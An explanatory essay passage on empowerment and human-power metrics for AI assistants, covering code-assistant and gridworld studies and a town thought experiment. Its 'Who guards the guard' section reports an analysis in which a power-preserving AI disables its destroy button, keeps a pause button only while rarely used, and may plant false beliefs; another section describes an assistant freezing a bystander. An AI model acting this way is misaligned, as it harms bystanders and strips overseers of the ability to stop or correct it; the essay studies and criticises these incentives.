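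Most of this work starts from a measure called empowerment. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its needs. They noticed that a bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money all have more options. They add that strategy in the board game Othello advanced when players learned to value positions that gave them more moves.

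### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens later. The calculation treats her actions as signals sent down a noisy line. If A is her action and S is the state that follows, the mutual information between them is the number of bits that S reveals about A:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log2 [p(s|a) / p(s)]

where p(a) is the probability that she takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that this leads to state s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. Empowerment is the channel capacity, which is the highest value that I(A; S) can reach under any set of probabilities p(a).

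On Monday, a resident gets whichever of the four places she asks for. Mutual information is highest if she picks each with probability 1/4, so her empowerment is 4 × 1/4 × log2 4 = 2 bits. On Tuesday she can reliably reach only three places, so her empowerment falls to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The formula takes the highest value over all the ways she might act, so the result doesn't depend on what she is likely to do. Her empowerment is 1.58 bits whether she longs to leave or has never thought of it. A system therefore can't improve this score by changing people's tastes, as it could with Goodin and Jackson's expected interference or Kreps's expected value. Empowerment also falls if people lose control while every place stays open. Suppose the system sends everyone who asks for the coast or the city to one of the two at random. Residents can still end up in any of the four places, but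 they can no longer choose between the coast and the city, so their empowerment is again 1.58 bits.

When each action has only one possible result, however, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out. It then ranks sets of options as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does, so it too gives undue credit for near-copies and terrible options. Empowerment also depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. If the coast, the city and the farm together contain 1,000 houses and each house counts as a separate state, closing "outside" reduces empowerment by only 0.0014 bits.

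Looking further ahead can increase the measured loss from closing the gate. Suppose a resident can move twice, and four valleys are reachable only from just beyond the gate. She can end up in any of eight places (3 bits) if the gate is open, but still only three (1.58 bits) if it is shut. However, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Someone who chooses among four actions every month has about 281 trillion sequences of actions over two years.

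Engineers therefore often use a simpler quantity. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, the control a person could have, from effective empowerment, the control a person's particular way of behaving actually exerts. A hiker on a summit has high potential empowerment because many trails start there, and she exercises control by walking down one or another. Practical assistants mostly aim at effective empowerment, which is easier to estimate. But if it is calculated from how people actually behave, it again depends on what they want. The woman who always chooses the coast has an effective empowerment of 0 bits on both days because her choice is completely predictable. The system could therefore close every other place without reducing her effective empowerment.

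### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large language models (LLMs) that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that rests on one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

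To train the assistant, the researchers cut finished programs at random points, and a language model estimated how predictable the rest of each program was. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 97% and 40%, each given what came before. The first three together have a probability of about 90%, and all four about 36%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop. The program could probably go several ways at the fourth, so the assistant leaves it to the programmer.

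Predictability limits empowerment because the next thing a person writes can't carry more information about the finished program than there was uncertainty about what she would write. If the text was predictable, she gives up little control by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text may also give her little control. For example, a variable name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

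Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming problems, using another language model to simulate the human programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with their assistant than with a more conventionally trained one. They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used both the new assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions.

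| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants clearly preferred an assistant that interrupted less, which is evidence of satisfaction, but the study did not measure how much control they had over their programs. It was also small and used only competition problems, which differ from most real programming.

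The larger difficulty is that a decision can be predictable and still matter to the person making it. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could infer which actions a person would predictably take and do them for her. That seems harmless for closing a bracket, but the woman on the coast predictably stays there, and most people's votes and marriages are predictable to those who know them well. An assistant that left people only their unpredictable decisions would take over many of the choices they care about most.

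### Counting goals

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham have developed a measure based on goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start with a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that she would attain it if she tried. Her power is

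W = log2 Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the possible goals. The AI never guesses which goal she really has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and they suggest setting it to 2.

If the possible goals are to live in each of the four places, W is 2 bits on Monday and 1.58 on Tuesday, the same as empowerment. The two measures differ when requests can fail. Suppose all four places are open, but half of all requests fail and leave the resident in a temporary camp. Her empowerment is 1 bit, but her power is log2 (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, the same as if she could reliably reach only one place.

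The probabilities also allow for people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out when an AI should ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and value success slightly less for each step of delay, asking a second time raises a person's delay-adjusted chance of getting what she meant from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a third time lowers it. They also prove that an AI with this aim would often make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, because people can plan better when they know what to expect.

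To combine people, the 2026 paper sets out conditions that a fair total should meet and proves that they require the form

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum now covers all the people and ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with least power. If ξ is 1 and every option is reliable, maximising P means minimising the sum of 1/n, where n is the number of goals each person can attain. Taking an option from someone who has two raises that sum by 1/2, while taking one from someone who has four raises it by only 1/12. The full objective also favours spreading power evenly over time and avoiding risks to it. Heitzig and Potham have the AI choose actions that score well more often, without always choosing the highest scorer, in case the score leaves out something important.

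They tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid. A locked door blocked a human from reaching a green square, and a robot had no information about where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows the objective can produce useful help without information about a person's goal. But the grid held only one human and one obstacle, and opening the door left nobody worse off.

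### Fewer options by choice

More options can make people choose worse, as some of the experiments on jam and chocolates found, and a system that maximised empowerment would keep adding to the menu. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this. They represent a fallible person as someone who picks the option she means from a menu of k with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With ζ = 2, the best menu has about e^β − 1 options. If β is 2, that is about 6. With 6 options she can effectively attain 6 × 0.60² = 2.1 goals, while with 24 she can attain only 24 × 0.24² = 1.4.

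But this adjustment could also justify closing the gate. Suppose the system estimates that residents choosing among four places pick the one they intend only half the time. By the same formula, they would choose correctly 60% of the time among three. Closing one place then raises the effective number of attainable goals from 4 × 0.5² = 1 to 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, and closing another raises it to 1.125. A system meant to increase human power could therefore close off half the town just because it rated the residents' judgement as poor.

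A defender can reply that people rarely move to the wrong place by mistake, and that explaining the choice would be a better remedy. If good advice allowed residents to choose correctly among all four places 90% of the time, they could effectively attain 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 goals. Heitzig and Potham's framework rewards a system for improving people's decisions. But the system still has to estimate how often people make mistakes, and it would be safer to forbid it from removing options based on that estimate.

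Some people want fewer options because they are making a commitment. A couple who marry give up some future options, as does a man who gives away the boat he might have escaped in. An AI whose only objective was to keep people's options open would have a reason to discourage such choices. Heitzig and Potham argue that their AI would delay and ask for confirmation but eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not achieve the goal of being committed.

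They also mention using human power as a constraint, so that the AI would help people with whatever they wanted as long as it did not expect human power to fall in the long run. This suits the town better than maximising options, because the system could stop adding options once people had a good range. But a constraint on total human power would not by itself protect the road, because the system could close it and make up the loss by opening something else.

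### One person's power and another's

An AI assistant that gives one person more options may leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

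| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant had no reason to free her. In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

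These results count against both kinds of assistant, but the one that served the user's goals did far more damage when it was most capable, freezing the bystander whenever she got in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowering assistant had less reason to do this because its calculations assumed that she would move at random. If so, her protection depended on that assumption, and a different one might have removed it.

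The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues tried this, bystanders gained power in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

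Heitzig and Potham's formula answers that question by giving the most weight to whoever has the least power. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other resident who also had only two options can justify taking away a resident's last real choice, but gains to two such residents can. If three residents have two options each, the sum of 1/n is 1.5. Leaving one of them with a single option while giving the other two five each lowers the sum to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. To rule out such trades even when 999 other people gain, designers would have to raise ξ to about 10, and the objective would then hardly respond to anyone except the people with the least power.

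The formula's total also depends on who is included in the sum. If people were removed when they died, the total would improve whenever someone with little power died, so the system would have to keep counting people after their deaths. Heitzig and Potham recognise that large-scale versions would run into problems of population ethics.

### Options that matter

Klyubin and colleagues saw from the start that empowerment ignores whether an ability is useful. They note that an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light would keep both its eyes and the flash, even if the light did nothing for it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove with an example that this becomes a serious fault in an AI assistant (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026).

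A person has three steps to reach one of four goals, and a robot can give her one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would give her the switches and leave all her goals out of reach. Adding more switches would widen the gap in empowerment between the two interfaces.

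The same thing can happen in the town. The table compares empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, assuming the possible goals are to live on the coast, in the city, on the farm or outside.

| What a resident can reliably do | Empowerment, in bits | Power, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Live in any of the four places | 2 | 2 |
| Live on the coast, in the city or on the farm | 1.58 | 1.58 |
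| The same, with a choice of two near-identical estates on the coast | 2 | 1.58 |
| Live only on the coast, with nine light switches to set as she likes | 9 | 0 |

Counting states has some merit when nobody knows which will matter. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with a limited number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees a person some ability to adapt to whatever task she is given next, as long as no kind of task is more likely to matter than another. This resembles Kreps's case for flexibility. But they also prove that the guarantee can disappear completely when some tasks matter more than others, as they usually do in human life.

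Listing goals solves the problem with the light switches, but the result then depends on how the list is written. If "living outside" is one goal, the measured loss from closing the gate is 0.42 bits. If the list instead has five ways of living outside, such as alone in the forest or in a village by a lake, the loss is 1.42 bits. If the list leaves out life beyond the gate because nobody has ever asked for it, the loss is zero. Heitzig and Potham admit that the list could be misspecified or manipulated. They suggest the alternative of treating every possible state of the world as a possible goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list, but this makes the position of each light switch a goal again.

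Designers therefore have to choose between a measure that needs no judgement about what matters and one that distinguishes a home from a light switch. The second seems better for people, but somebody has to make the judgement, as with Mitelut and colleagues' list of goals and the value of each. The residents could draw up a broad list themselves and include lives that none of them currently wants. If they left those out, the system would overlook the road.

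### Who guards the guard

A system that protects people's options still decides which ones to protect, and if nobody can overrule it, it dominates them no matter how many options it leaves open. Heitzig and Potham's own analysis shows such a system resisting control. They consider an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most of the assumptions they tried, the AI disables the destroy button, because people are more powerful with its help and destroying it would permanently reduce their power.

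The AI usually leaves the pause button working, but only if it doesn't expect people to use the button much. In one calculation, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the AI keeps the button enabled if the chance of her pressing it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. Residents who distrusted the system would be the most likely to lose the button, even though they needed it most.

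Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other unwelcome incentives. Their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped them coordinate. It might gain power faster than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might also come to rely on a convenient but inaccurate model of the world in which people have more power than they do. They call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

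They can reply that these effects occur only when human power increases by their measure, and that an AI that satisfies wants would also have to decide what people want and might resist being switched off. This is a fair comparison, but it doesn't help residents who disagree with the measure, because the system disables the button they would use to act on their disagreement. A fixed rule that the calculation can't override should therefore protect people's ability to stop the system, and people, not the system, should hold the means of enforcing it.

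One change that Heitzig and Potham suggest would at least give the system a reason to keep people independent. Designers could make it assume a small chance that it will break down or start trying to reduce human power. A system planning for its own breakdown would have to consider how the residents would eat the next day. It would have reason to teach the children to store grain and set bones, and to keep the road in repair, even though nobody had asked for either. If it also planned for the possibility that it would try to reduce human power, it might have a reason to leave the destroy button alone. The strength of these reasons would depend on the probability the designers chose. If they set the chance of failure at one in a billion, the system could still conclude that better breakfasts were worth more than maintaining the road. Heitzig and Potham have not tested this change.
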